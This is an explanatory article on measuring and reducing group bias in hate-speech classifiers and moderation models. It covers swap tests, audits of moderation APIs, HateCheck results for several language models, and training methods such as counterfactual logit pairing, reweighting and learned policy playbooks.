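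The second method, called SHAP, estimates how much each word contributes to a score. A program hides different combinations of words, scores each version, and averages how much the score changes when a given word is revealed. In an invented example, the text "gay people" scores 0.1 with both words hidden, 0.5 with only "gay" visible, 0.1 with only "people" visible, and 0.6 with both visible. Revealing "gay" first adds 0.4 and revealing it second adds 0.5, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives "people" a contribution of 0.05.

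This takes many queries per sentence, so the team applied it only to sentences that a service had misclassified. Two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and recorded the apparent cause of each error. Neutral sentences in which only the group term raised the score accounted for 27% of the causes recorded for Microsoft's false positives, 20% for Amazon's, 18% for Google's, 15% for OpenAI's and 6% for Perspective API's. The coding required judgement, and the two researchers' agreement on false positives was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

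The two methods can disagree because they use different comparisons. The swap test shows whether "Muslims" raises a score more than "Christians" does, while SHAP shows whether "Muslims" raises it compared with a hidden word. For example, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jews in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, although only half were toxic. Given such error rates, Hartmann and colleagues expected the swap test to show a strong bias against Muslims as well, but it didn't. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" caused the errors. Another possibility is that mentioning any religion raised the service's scores, as Fryer and colleagues suspected of Perspective API. Swapping one religion for another would hide this effect. "Christians" was among the words that contributed most to the false positives of Google's service on HateXplain.

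### Two audits with opposite rankings

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai with Perspective API. In their tests, Google's service was the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair. But Hartmann and colleagues had earlier found that OpenAI's service was the least biased in their swap test and that Google's had the weakest overall performance.

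The main reason is probably that Achara and Chhabra compared real comments instead of swapping terms. Human raters had labelled each comment with the group it mentioned. For each service, Achara and Chhabra tested demographic parity by comparing the share of comments flagged for one group, such as heterosexual people, with the share for all other groups in the same category combined. For OpenAI's service, the shares differed by 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability.

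A gap in demographic parity may only mean that commenters insulted some groups more often than others. Achara and Chhabra partly addressed this by repeating the comparison on comments that another classifier had rated as negative towards the group, but the negative comments about some groups may still have been more severe than those about others.

A service that flags almost everything also scores well on demographic parity, because the share of comments flagged is then close to 100% for every group. Google's service flagged a much larger proportion of comments than the other three. Achara and Chhabra's baseline, which labelled comments at random, was almost perfectly fair by this measure. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective API look fairer and Google's service look less fair.

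The swap results of Hartmann and colleagues are better evidence on whether a group term changes the verdict. Achara and Chhabra's figures are more relevant to how much of the actual discussion about each group a website would lose, if its comments resemble those in their data.

### Repeating an old audit

All three 2025 audits included Perspective API, which closes on 31 December 2026. According to the API's notice, Jigsaw will not offer direct support for moving to another service.

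Even before the closure, a repeated audit might not test the same model. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without publishing version numbers, according to a 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues of research with the API. When researchers rescored one widely used collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. OpenAI's moderation service also changed. Achara and Chhabra tested text-moderation-007, while Fasching and Lelkes tested the "omni-moderation" model. A finding about either service therefore applies to a particular version and date.

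Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can keep studying the API after it closes. The archive can help them check old results, but they won't be able to change a group term in an archived text and get a new score.

Perspective API seems never to have lost its tendency to flag harmless texts about gay people. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a new run of HateBench, which tests classifiers on texts written by language models. Of the 595 texts about gay people that Perspective API flagged as hateful, 508 (about 85%) were harmless, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". All but one of the other classifiers also performed badly on this group. The problem did not appear in the original HateBench results, so the newer texts probably explain part of it. The texts also differ from group to group, so the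 word "gay" may not be the only cause.

### Hatred of women in current language models

Wang and Song returned to HateCheck in September 2026 to test four language models that researchers and companies can use to label text in bulk: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They asked each model to classify a sentence as hateful or non-hateful and to give a confidence score and a brief reason. The first round of prompts did not define hate speech.

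All four models had balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966, so any of them would seem fit for use by the usual standard of agreement with human labels. Wang and Song then compared verdicts within the 421 shared templates. The table shows how often changing the group changed the verdict on a hateful template, and the excess error for women, counting only missed attacks.

| Model | Hateful templates with a changed verdict | Excess misses for women, in percentage points (95% interval) |
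|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Hy4's 10.5% is about 34 of the 325 hateful templates, and MiniMax's 0.9% is about three. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for attacks on immigrants than for attacks on the other groups. No other group had a miss rate clearly above the average in any model.

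The weakness with women is similar to the one Röttger and colleagues found in their BERT classifiers, but far smaller. Wang and Song also cite a 2024 evaluation that found the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They conclude that the problem is "structural", meaning it persists across different kinds of model. They may be right, but MiniMax shows little sign of the problem, so it is at least avoidable.

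The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because Wang and Song resampled templates as if they were independent, which counts some failures twice. Nine of Hy4's 32 misses on women were misspelled versions of attacks, and HateCheck often contains the correctly spelled version as a separate template. Hy4's errors on such pairs had a correlation of 0.55, so a model that misses one version is likely to miss the other. The double counting is unlikely to matter much for Hy4 and DeepSeek, whose results are far from zero, but GLM's result is less secure.

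### Comparing the models' stated reasons

Wang and Song next looked at templates where a model missed the attack on women but caught the same attack on another group. They compared the reasons the model gave for the two verdicts:

1. A program searched the reason for the missed sentence for phrases that denied an attack on a group or treated the remark as personal, such as "personal dislike" or "toward an individual".
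2. It searched the reasons for the correctly flagged versions for references to a protected group or characteristic.
3. A template counted as a contrast if the program found both.

Hy4 showed the contrast in 22 of its 30 such templates, DeepSeek in 9 of 16, GLM in 4 of 6, and MiniMax in neither of its two. When Hy4 missed an attack on women, its reason contained a denial or a personal reading 73% of the time, compared with 4% of the time for the versions about other groups that it flagged correctly.

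In explaining its verdicts, Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but described the same remark about trans people as aversion towards a group. GLM called a threat to murder "that woman" a hyperbolic expression of frustration, but called the same threat against "that trans person" explicit and hateful.

A language model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Wang and Song accept this and treat the reasons as the models' stated criteria. The reasons are still useful to know because a moderator who sees one beside the verdict may be persuaded by it.

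Some of these pairs may also deserve different labels, even under a symmetric definition. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, and a threat to murder her may have nothing to do with her sex. Few people say "that trans person" unless being trans matters to their point, so a threat to murder "that trans person" is stronger evidence of hatred towards a group. HateCheck's definition covers abuse of people for being members of a group, so GLM's distinction is arguably correct under it.

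This defence doesn't cover all the errors. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which names no individual, but caught the same sentence about all six other groups. An auditor could find out how much of the gap comes from the doubtful pairs by recalculating the excess error without the templates that point to one person.

### Adding a definition to the prompt

The gap may exist because the prompt didn't make clear whether sex counts as a protected characteristic. To test this, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt and reran all 2,947 sentences from the shared templates. The definition lists sex and gender identity as protected characteristics.

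The gap for women narrowed but did not close. Hy4's excess misses fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6 and GLM's from 1.6 to 1.5. DeepSeek still missed the threat to murder "that woman", and its stated reason was that the threat did not target her for being a member of a protected group.

The definition may have affected the gap, although Wang and Song say it left the gap intact. The 95% interval for the change in DeepSeek's gap runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition may have removed nearly all of the 4.4-point gap or none of it. For Hy4, the interval runs from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 0.5, and even a fall of 3.7 would leave more than half of the original gap.

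The definition had a clearer effect on immigrants, making attacks on them more likely to be missed. The definition lists national or ethnic origin but doesn't mention immigrants. Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 attacks that it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants as a protected group. Röttger and colleagues had included immigrants in HateCheck under national origin, so the definition agrees with HateCheck's labels only if the reader takes national origin to include immigrants.

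Hy4 applied the definition literally, as a human moderator might have done, so the 13 new errors are partly due to the definition. They also show that a prompt can make a classifier less even-handed towards a group that the prompt's writer never considered. The writer would discover this only by rerunning the swap test with the new prompt.

What counts as an error also depends, for all groups, on how hate speech is defined. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences in HateCheck, but would have shared only about three errors if their errors were independent. Of the 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group. The models seem to apply a broader definition of hate speech, which a website that bans all personal abuse might prefer.

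### Which sentences each group's test contains

Most of the differences in false positives that Wang and Song found across HateCheck shrank or disappeared on the shared templates, but the differences in missed attacks remained. GLM's apparent bias against Black people was one of the differences that shrank, since much of it came from reclaimed slurs.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of ordinary harmless sentences and 50% of reclaimed slurs, whichever group they concern. The test for one group contains 100 ordinary sentences, and the test for another contains 100 ordinary sentences and 20 reclaimed slurs. The expected false positive rate is 2% for the first group and 10% for the second, even though the classifier treats each kind of sentence the same way for both groups.

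The remedy here is to train the classifier to recognize reclaimed slurs, and making it less sensitive to the group's name would do little. Readers of an audit should therefore check whether it tested every group with the same sentences before accepting that a classifier is biased against one of them.

False positives may still often depend on the group term. HateCheck's shared templates compare seven groups that are often targets of hate, whereas Hartmann and colleagues compared marginalised groups with dominant ones. They found clear differences between terms such as "gay" and their majority counterparts in harmless sentences that were otherwise identical.

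Wang and Song also found a serious error that occurred evenly across the groups. MiniMax, the most consistent model on hateful templates, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. Its explanations identified the quotation but gave the quoted words as the reason for flagging the sentence. Sending low-confidence cases to a human moderator would catch few of MiniMax's mistakes, because the model reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of them.

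### Evidence on Western models

All four models Wang and Song tested come from Chinese providers, and all the test sentences are in English. The study therefore doesn't show how the same models behave in Chinese or how American or European models behave on the same templates. HateCheck has also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on its sentences, in which case they could be less accurate on new attacks.

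Fasching and Lelkes tested Western models on identical sentences, but the versions they tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now old. Two studies from 2026 add some indirect evidence.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports tests of eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families on hate speech against ten groups. It measures the chance that a model scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was lowest for women, at 0.57, but at most 0.02 higher for Black people, Muslims and white people. It was highest for LGBTQ+ people, at 0.69. Every model did worst on either women or Black people. These results fit the gap that Wang and Song found, but each group had different texts, so hatred of women may have been harder to recognise in this dataset.

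*Unequal Verdicts* (2026) does use identical sentences, but for a different task. Six language models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, judged whether statements were true or false when only the speaker's job title changed between male, female and neutral forms. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pair of titles. Llama-3.2 3B changed its verdict most often but in no clear direction, which suggests general instability. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B called statements false more often when the speaker was a man. Western models can therefore be sensitive to a change of gender alone, but a bias in judging a speaker's honesty does not show how a model would judge an attack on women.

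Someone choosing a model for moderation can test it directly with HateCheck, which is public. Running its shared templates for all seven groups takes only 2,947 queries. Once the tester has chosen a definition of hate speech, adding men, straight people, Christians and white people to the same templates would take another 1,684 queries and would show whether the model treats majorities differently.

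## Training or instructing a classifier to pass

A developer whose classifier fails the same-structure test can retrain it or, if it is a prompted language model, change its instructions. In 2018, Garg and colleagues compared three ways of retraining a toxicity classifier: blindness, augmentation and counterfactual logit pairing. All three start from a list of group terms, so the training does not cover terms missing from the list.

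### How the three methods work

Blindness replaces every listed group term with the same placeholder before the classifier processes the text. "I am a gay man" and "I am a straight man" both become "I am a [group] man", so they get the same score, and the CTF gap on listed terms is zero by design. The classifier can still detect that a sentence names a group, but not which one, so it can't distinguish "That's so gay" from "That's so straight". Its score can also still depend on words associated with a group, such as "mosque".

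Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments and gives each copy the label of its original. If raters labelled "I am a gay man" harmless, the developer adds copies such as "I am a straight man" and "I am a Muslim man", also labelled harmless. Once every comment has a copy for every group, "gay" appears in toxic comments no more often than "straight" does. Treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity, the shortcut that Dixon and colleagues found in Jigsaw's classifier, then no longer helps the classifier predict the training labels. But a copied label can be wrong. If "That's so gay" is labelled toxic, augmentation teaches the classifier that "That's so straight" is toxic too.

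Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) changes the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. The ordinary loss measures how far the classifier's scores are from the raters' labels. CLP adds a penalty for scoring the two sentences of a pair differently:

$$J(f(x), y) + \lambda\,|g(x) - g(x')|$$

Here *x* is a training comment, *y* is its label, and *x'* is a copy in which a program has replaced each group term with another chosen at random. *J* is the ordinary loss, *f*(*x*) is the score and *g*(*x*) is the logit. The developer chooses the weight λ. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears, and a larger λ lets training trade more accuracy for consistency.

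Suppose raters labelled "That's so gay" toxic and the program replaced "gay" with "straight". The table shows the loss for three ways of scoring the pair, using the standard loss for a toxic comment, ln(1 + e<sup>−g(x)</sup>).

| Logits for "gay" and "straight" | Ordinary loss | Difference in logits | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −3 (flags only the insult) | 0.13 | 5 | 0.38 | 5.13 |
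| −3 and −3 (flags neither) | 3.05 | 0 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 2 and 2 (flags both) | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Scoring the two sentences differently adds much less to the loss than missing the insult when λ = 0.05, but more when λ = 1. Flagging both sentences gives the lowest loss for this one comment, but a classifier that did so by treating every group term as a sign of toxicity would have a higher loss on harmless comments, which make up most of the training data. A heavy penalty can therefore lower both scores.

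### What the training changed in 2018

Garg and colleagues used 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments and their list of 50 group terms, training with 35 of the terms and keeping the other 15 for testing. They trained each version of the classifier ten times and averaged the results. They measured the gaps on comments from a different forum, where people mentioned groups more often.

The first three columns of figures in the table are CTF gaps. The last two measure group fairness, as the average difference between groups in the share of harmless comments left unflagged and in the share of toxic comments flagged. Lower is better, except that a small gap on toxic comments may mean the classifier has stopped recognising asymmetric counterfactuals.

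| Training | Harmless comments, trained terms | Harmless comments, unseen terms | Toxic comments, trained terms | Group difference, harmless left alone | Group difference, toxic caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
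| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

At λ = 1, CLP cut the gap on harmless comments by 95% for the 35 group terms used in training, but by only about 8% for unseen terms. Dorner and colleagues later found a similar limit when they tested classifiers on kinds of pairs absent from training.

The mildest penalty, λ = 0.05, is arguably the best setting in the table. It only halved the gap on harmless comments, but no other treatment also narrowed both differences between groups. The heavier penalties widened the difference in how often the classifier caught toxic comments about different groups.

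Augmentation reduced the gaps surprisingly little, and on harmless template sentences it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. It worked better in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, a student project at Carleton College by Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues. They added all 34 possible copies of each comment that contained a training term. When they added only one random copy, the gaps shrank less. The original experiment's description doesn't give the number of copies, so its weak result may be partly due to using few copies.

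### The attacks that a consistent classifier misses

None of the methods seemed to reduce overall accuracy. The chance that the classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one stayed between 0.962 and 0.964. But that figure covers all Wikipedia comments, and most of them probably name no group. Among comments that did name one, the classifiers with smaller gaps flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones at a threshold of 0.5.

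Garg and colleagues examined this loss by comparing the ordinary classifier with CLP at λ = 5. CLP missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary classifier missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, and none of the 20, had asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier that ignores the group is likely to miss comments that are toxic only because of the group they name.

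The other 56 comments, about two thirds of the loss, need a different explanation. Perhaps the ordinary classifier caught some borderline attacks only because the group term raised their scores above the threshold. Removing the term's influence would then lose those attacks along with the false positives. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the attacks but add false positives.

Zeng and colleagues found a much steeper loss. They trained on the same Wikipedia comments but tested on Civil Comments, the public dataset Dorner and colleagues also used. With a large λ, their classifier reached a gap near zero by labeling most comments harmless. They suggest that the change of dataset made the problem worse, and they question whether CLP suits every dataset. The same trade-off appeared in both experiments but differed in size, so a developer has to measure it on the website's own comments.

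#### Why sparing the toxic comments did not help

Garg and colleagues tried to protect asymmetric counterfactuals by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, so that the classifier could still score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently. This failed, because at λ = 1 the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, close to the 0.010 under the full penalty. The gap on unseen terms rose slightly, from 0.091 to 0.095.

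This happened because the network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same embedding in every comment. Training can easily reduce the penalty on harmless comments by making the embeddings of all the group terms nearly identical, but then the network can hardly distinguish the groups in toxic comments either. The average similarity between group terms, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, was 0.25 in the ordinary classifier. At λ = 5, it was 0.87 with the full penalty and 0.81 with the penalty on harmless comments only.

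CLP had therefore trained the network to treat group terms almost interchangeably, as the blind classifier does, but to score them differently. A group term on its own scored 0.12 on average after CLP, while the blind classifier's placeholder scored 0.54. This is why the network trained with CLP gave all five "Some people are …" sentences a score of about 0.14, whereas the blind classifier flagged four of them.

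### Keeping only the likely swaps

Instead of sparing all toxic comments, a developer can choose the pairs one by one. In their 2021 paper, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues let a language model do the choosing. They used GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, which estimates how probable each word is after the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, or its likelihood. The rule is to keep a swap only if the new sentence is at least as likely as the original:

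$$x_{cf} = \{\,x' \in \text{substitute}(x, S) : P(x) \le P(x')\,\}$$

$$\log P(x) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

*S* is a list of 77 group terms, and substitute(*x*, *S*) is the set of all swapped versions of sentence *x*. *P*(*x*) is the likelihood of the sentence, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of its words. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compute because the probabilities are tiny. The remaining versions, *x<sub>cf</sub>*, go into the CLP penalty whether or not the original post was hateful.

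The table applies the rule to "Immigrants should go back to their countries", with invented probabilities.

| Group term | Probability of the term | Probability of the rest, given the term | Likelihood | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants (original) | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Mexicans | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Keep |
| Women | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Discard |
| Sikhs | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Discard |

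The rule handles "Mexicans" and "women" as intended. It discards "women" because the rest of the sentence rarely follows that word. But it also discards "Sikhs", although the sentence is just as coherent and hateful about Sikhs. This happens because the likelihood includes the frequency of the group term itself, and people write about Sikhs less often. Swaps to small or seldom-mentioned groups therefore tend to drop out of the training.

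#### The human checks

The researchers checked the rule on about two million posts from Gab, a far-right social network. Each post mentioned one group, and they ranked it by likelihood against versions of the same post with the group term swapped. The original ranked first in 2.9% of cases, which they took as a sign of a stereotype tied to that group. They then hid the group term in 500 of these posts and asked three annotators to pick it from four options. The annotators were right 74.88% of the time on average, compared with 25% expected by chance.

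This shows that the surrounding words often reveal the group, but only for the posts where the model's ranking was most decisive. Another check came closer to what the rule has to do in training. For each of 250 sentences, annotators chose which of two substitutions better preserved the sentence's hatefulness and likelihood. They agreed with the model 63.07% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a modest result for a rule that decides which groups get equal treatment.

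The researchers annotated the sentences themselves. They justify this by their experience with hate speech and their shared definition of a stereotype, and they had not seen the sentences before. But they knew what the method was supposed to find, and people who share a definition will agree more than moderators or members of the groups concerned might. Outside annotators who judged only whether the two sentences deserve the same label would have been a better test.

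#### Results on two datasets

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on about 27,000 labelled posts from Gab and 11,000 from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, with λ set to 0.2. The table shows F1, an accuracy measure that counts both missed hate and false alarms (100 is perfect), and the gap on two sets of sentences. In the template sentences, the group should make no difference. The stereotype sentences express a stereotype about one group, and the researchers replaced that group with the others.

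| Training | Gab: F1 | Gab: template gap | Gab: stereotype gap | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: template gap | Stormfront: stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.30 | 1.99 | 2.22 | 78.52 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Group terms masked | 71.24 | 1.99 | 1.78 | 70.91 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| CLP, non-hateful posts only | 70.02 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 77.62 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| CLP, random words | 66.45 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 80.62 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
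| CLP, likely swaps | 73.31 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 81.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The likelihood rule more than halved the template gap on both datasets without lowering F1. It also made false positive rates more even across groups. On *New York Times* sentences, their standard deviation fell from 6.6 to 2.4 for the Gab classifier and from 11.5 to 2.0 for the Stormfront classifier.

Masking hides the group from the classifier, so it should bring the template gap to zero, yet the masked classifiers have exactly the same template gap as the ordinary ones. Perhaps the masking applied only during training. Some gaps are also above 1, which conflicts with the paper's appendix, where the gap is described as a cosine similarity, a measure that cannot exceed 1. On Stormfront, pairing posts with copies containing random words raised F1 by 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 points for the likelihood rule. Some of the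 likelihood rule's gain there may therefore come from adding the extra penalty at all, rather than from choosing the pairs well.

### A stereotype as the test for equal treatment

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood rule relies on GPT-2's biases. They reason that a model that has learned society's stereotypes can recognise a sentence that depends on one. But harmless sentences can depend on the same associations. If GPT-2 links terrorism with Muslims, it will assign a lower likelihood to "Christians condemned the terrorist attack" than to the same sentence about Muslims, and the rule will discard the version about Christians. The classifier may then continue to score the harmless sentence about Muslims higher, which is the error the training was meant to correct. A penalty on all harmless comments would have kept this pair.

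The rule's result also depends on which version somebody posted. If the original is "Jews control the banks", the rule correctly drops the version about Norwegians because it is less likely. But if somebody posted "Norwegians control the banks", the version about Jews is more likely and stays in, so the penalty pushes the classifier to score the two sentences alike. At least one direction passes for any pair, so the rule never identifies a pair as deserving different labels. This matters less in practice because few people post the sentence about Norwegians.

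The results don't show that the classifier kept its ability to tell such pairs apart. In *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, an earlier version of the work, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020) expected the gap on stereotype sentences to be larger after training, because those pairs are asymmetric. On Stormfront it shrank from 0.50 to 0.04, as small as the gap on template sentences, while F1 fell from 53.4 to 49.6. They attributed this partly to stereotypes that are not hateful. In the 2021 paper, they treat a smaller gap on stereotype sentences as better.

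The method made classifiers more consistent on every kind of pair, including those it was designed to exempt. The group terms may have merged, as they did in the 2018 experiment. Researchers could check this directly by having people label the stereotype pairs and counting how often the classifier gets both sentences right.

### Edits that are meant to change the label

Developers looking for ready-made training pairs will come across "counterfactually augmented data". In this procedure, an editor usually makes the smallest change that reverses a sentence's label, rather than swapping the group as the name suggests. For example, the editor could turn the sexist "Women are terrible drivers" into "Women are not terrible drivers" or "Some people are terrible drivers", both of which get the label "not sexist".

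The edit that removes "women" teaches the classifier that this word makes the difference between sexist and harmless. Augmentation with group swaps is supposed to teach that it doesn't. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested how training on edited sentences affects sexism and hate speech classifiers. They replaced part of the original training data with such sentences and measured errors on tweets containing group terms and on HateCheck.

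The edited data made the classifiers better overall. On the tweets, a BERT classifier went from missing 44% of hateful posts to missing 24%. But its false positive rate rose from 36% to 43%, and false positives rose in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the BERT hate speech classifier on HateCheck, where the rate fell from 24% to 8%. More than half of the edits in its training data changed emotional words such as "hate", and it had learned that sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims" are harmless.

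Sen and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on edits to group terms had the highest false positive rates on HateCheck, and that training on a mix of edit types reduced false positives. They did not test swapped pairs, so the effect on the same-structure test is unknown. A classifier that relies more on the word "women" seems more likely to fail that test.

### Reweighting, robust training and abstention

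Some newer methods don't use pairs. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compared ordinary training with two methods that change how much each comment counts. Both methods group comments by identity and label, so harmless comments mentioning Muslims form one group. Reweighting gives more influence to comments in small groups. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting influence towards the group on which the classifier is currently doing worst. The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, and the data came from Civil Comments.

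Both methods reproduced the trade-off from 2018. After ordinary training, a toxic comment that named no group scored above a harmless comment mentioning white people 78% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 88% and Group DRO to 87%, so mentioning white people raised a comment's score less. But the chance that a toxic comment mentioning white people scored above a harmless one that named no group fell from 95% to 83% with reweighting and to 86% with Group DRO.

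Improving a classifier's ranking did not always improve its verdicts. At a threshold of 0.5, the error rate on comments mentioning white people exceeded the rate on comments naming no group by 19.9 percentage points after ordinary training, 21.7 after reweighting and 20.5 after Group DRO. Reweighting and Group DRO also produced some confident mistakes. Ordinary training gave no harmless comment mentioning gay or lesbian people a score above 0.99, but reweighting gave 4.3% of them such a score. That is at most five comments, since the test set contained only 129 about this group, but a website that automatically deletes everything above 0.99 would have removed them.

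With abstention, the classifier decides only the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to human moderators. After ordinary training, handing over the 30% of comments it was least confident about cut the error rate on the remainder from 5.35% to 0.75%. For comments mentioning white people, the error rate never fell below 14%, however many comments the classifier handed over, because it was confident in many of its wrong verdicts. After training with Group DRO, abstention did not work at all, because the classifier's confidence no longer indicated which verdicts were right.

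All of Surana's measures compare different comments about different groups. Reweighting could make a classifier more consistent on swapped pairs by weakening its reliance on group terms, but the training does not compare the two sentences of a pair, and the study did not test any swapped pairs. If a classifier can abstain, an auditor should count "sent to a moderator" as a third verdict. A system that publishes "I am a straight man" at once but sends "I am a gay man" to a moderator treats its users differently, even if the moderator approves the post an hour later.

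### Pairing for language models

For language models, the closest successor to CLP comes from Meta, where Demir and colleagues trained a small chatbot on requests that differed only in a person's race or sex. Developers commonly train chatbots to earn higher scores from a reward model, a program that scores answers. Demir and colleagues found that this ordinary training made answers more helpful but also made them differ more between groups. One cause was that the reward model scored the same answer higher when the request mentioned a man or a white person.

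Their most successful method worked around this bias as follows:

1. The chatbot writes several answers to each version of a request, for example one about a woman and one about a man.
2. A program rewrites the answers about the man so that they refer to a woman.
3. The reward model scores both sets of answers as replies to the request about the woman. Any preference it has for one sex now affects both sets equally.
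4. Training penalises the difference between the two average scores, and then does the same with the request about the man.

This method does measure swapped pairs, but in open-ended answers rather than hate speech verdicts. It left smaller differences between the paired answers than ordinary training did. The differences still grew during training with this method and all the alternatives, so the chatbot ended up more helpful but less even-handed than it started.

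Two of the findings may matter for moderation. The variant most like CLP, which penalised differences in the probability of each next word, did poorly on open-ended answers but well on tests with a fixed set of answers, and a hate speech verdict is a choice from a fixed set. The researchers also applied the penalty only to pairs that should get the same answer, and the chatbot still answered well where the two requests needed different answers. The 2018 classifier could not tell these two kinds of pair apart. A modern language model represents a word differently depending on the sentence around it, which may help it treat "gay" and "straight" alike in one context and differently in another.

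*COFT* (2026), a newer method related to blindness, runs a language model on a prompt twice, once as written and once with the sensitive terms masked, and blends the two sets of logits before choosing each next word. It also rejects words that are improbable in either version. It requires no retraining, and the developer can adjust the blend instead of hiding the group completely. However, the method targets step-by-step reasoning, and it shares blindness's problem that a model without access to the group can't detect an attack that depends on it.

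### Learned rules for a moderation prompt

Many companies now moderate by putting their written policy into a language model's prompt, which lets them change the instructions but not the training. A more detailed prompt doesn't necessarily make the model even-handed, since Wang and Song found that adding a definition of hate speech did not close the gap for women. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) have a second language model write the extra instructions, based on the first model's errors.

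Their system, LEDGER, leaves the official policy unchanged and adds a "playbook" of about ten rules:

1. The moderating model classifies a few hundred labelled posts using the policy alone.
2. The second model studies the errors and writes rules. Some describe exceptions, and the moderating model has to check these before the rules that describe violations. Each rule also states when it doesn't apply.
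3. The moderating model classifies the posts again and cites the rules it used.
4. For each rule, the system counts the errors it fixed and the correct verdicts it spoiled. It then locks reliable rules, has the second model revise doubtful ones, and deletes those that are useless or harmful.

On HateXplain, the playbook's rules raised average F1 across the three labels (hateful, offensive and normal) from 58.9 to 68.4. The test set contained 137 posts that mentioned one of eight groups but that annotators had not labelled hateful. With the rules, the model wrongly called 23 of these posts hateful (16.8%), down from 56 (40.9%). It also got better at identifying hateful posts, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging fewer posts.

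The groups did not benefit equally. False positives disappeared for posts about gay people, women and refugees, but for posts about Jews they fell only from nine out of 11 (81.8%) to seven (63.6%). When a different model wrote the rules, the rate for posts about Black people did not improve.

On Social Bias Frames, a dataset of posts with implied stereotypes, the playbook raised the false positive rate from 7.4% to 18.5%, although with only 27 relevant posts this was an increase from two errors to five. The policy alone had mostly missed hateful posts in this dataset, so the system wrote more rules for catching them. It also penalised a playbook only if the false positive rate for posts about these groups rose by more than 10 percentage points, which is generous when the starting rate is 7%.

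Badhe and Tiwari measured accuracy and group error rates but did not test swapped pairs. The wording of the HateXplain playbook gives reason to doubt that it would do well on such pairs. One rule treats homophobic and gendered insults in casual use as offensive rather than hateful. The main rule for hateful posts lists racial, ethnic, antisemitic, religious and transphobic slurs, but not homophobic ones. Changing the group in an insult can therefore change which rule applies.

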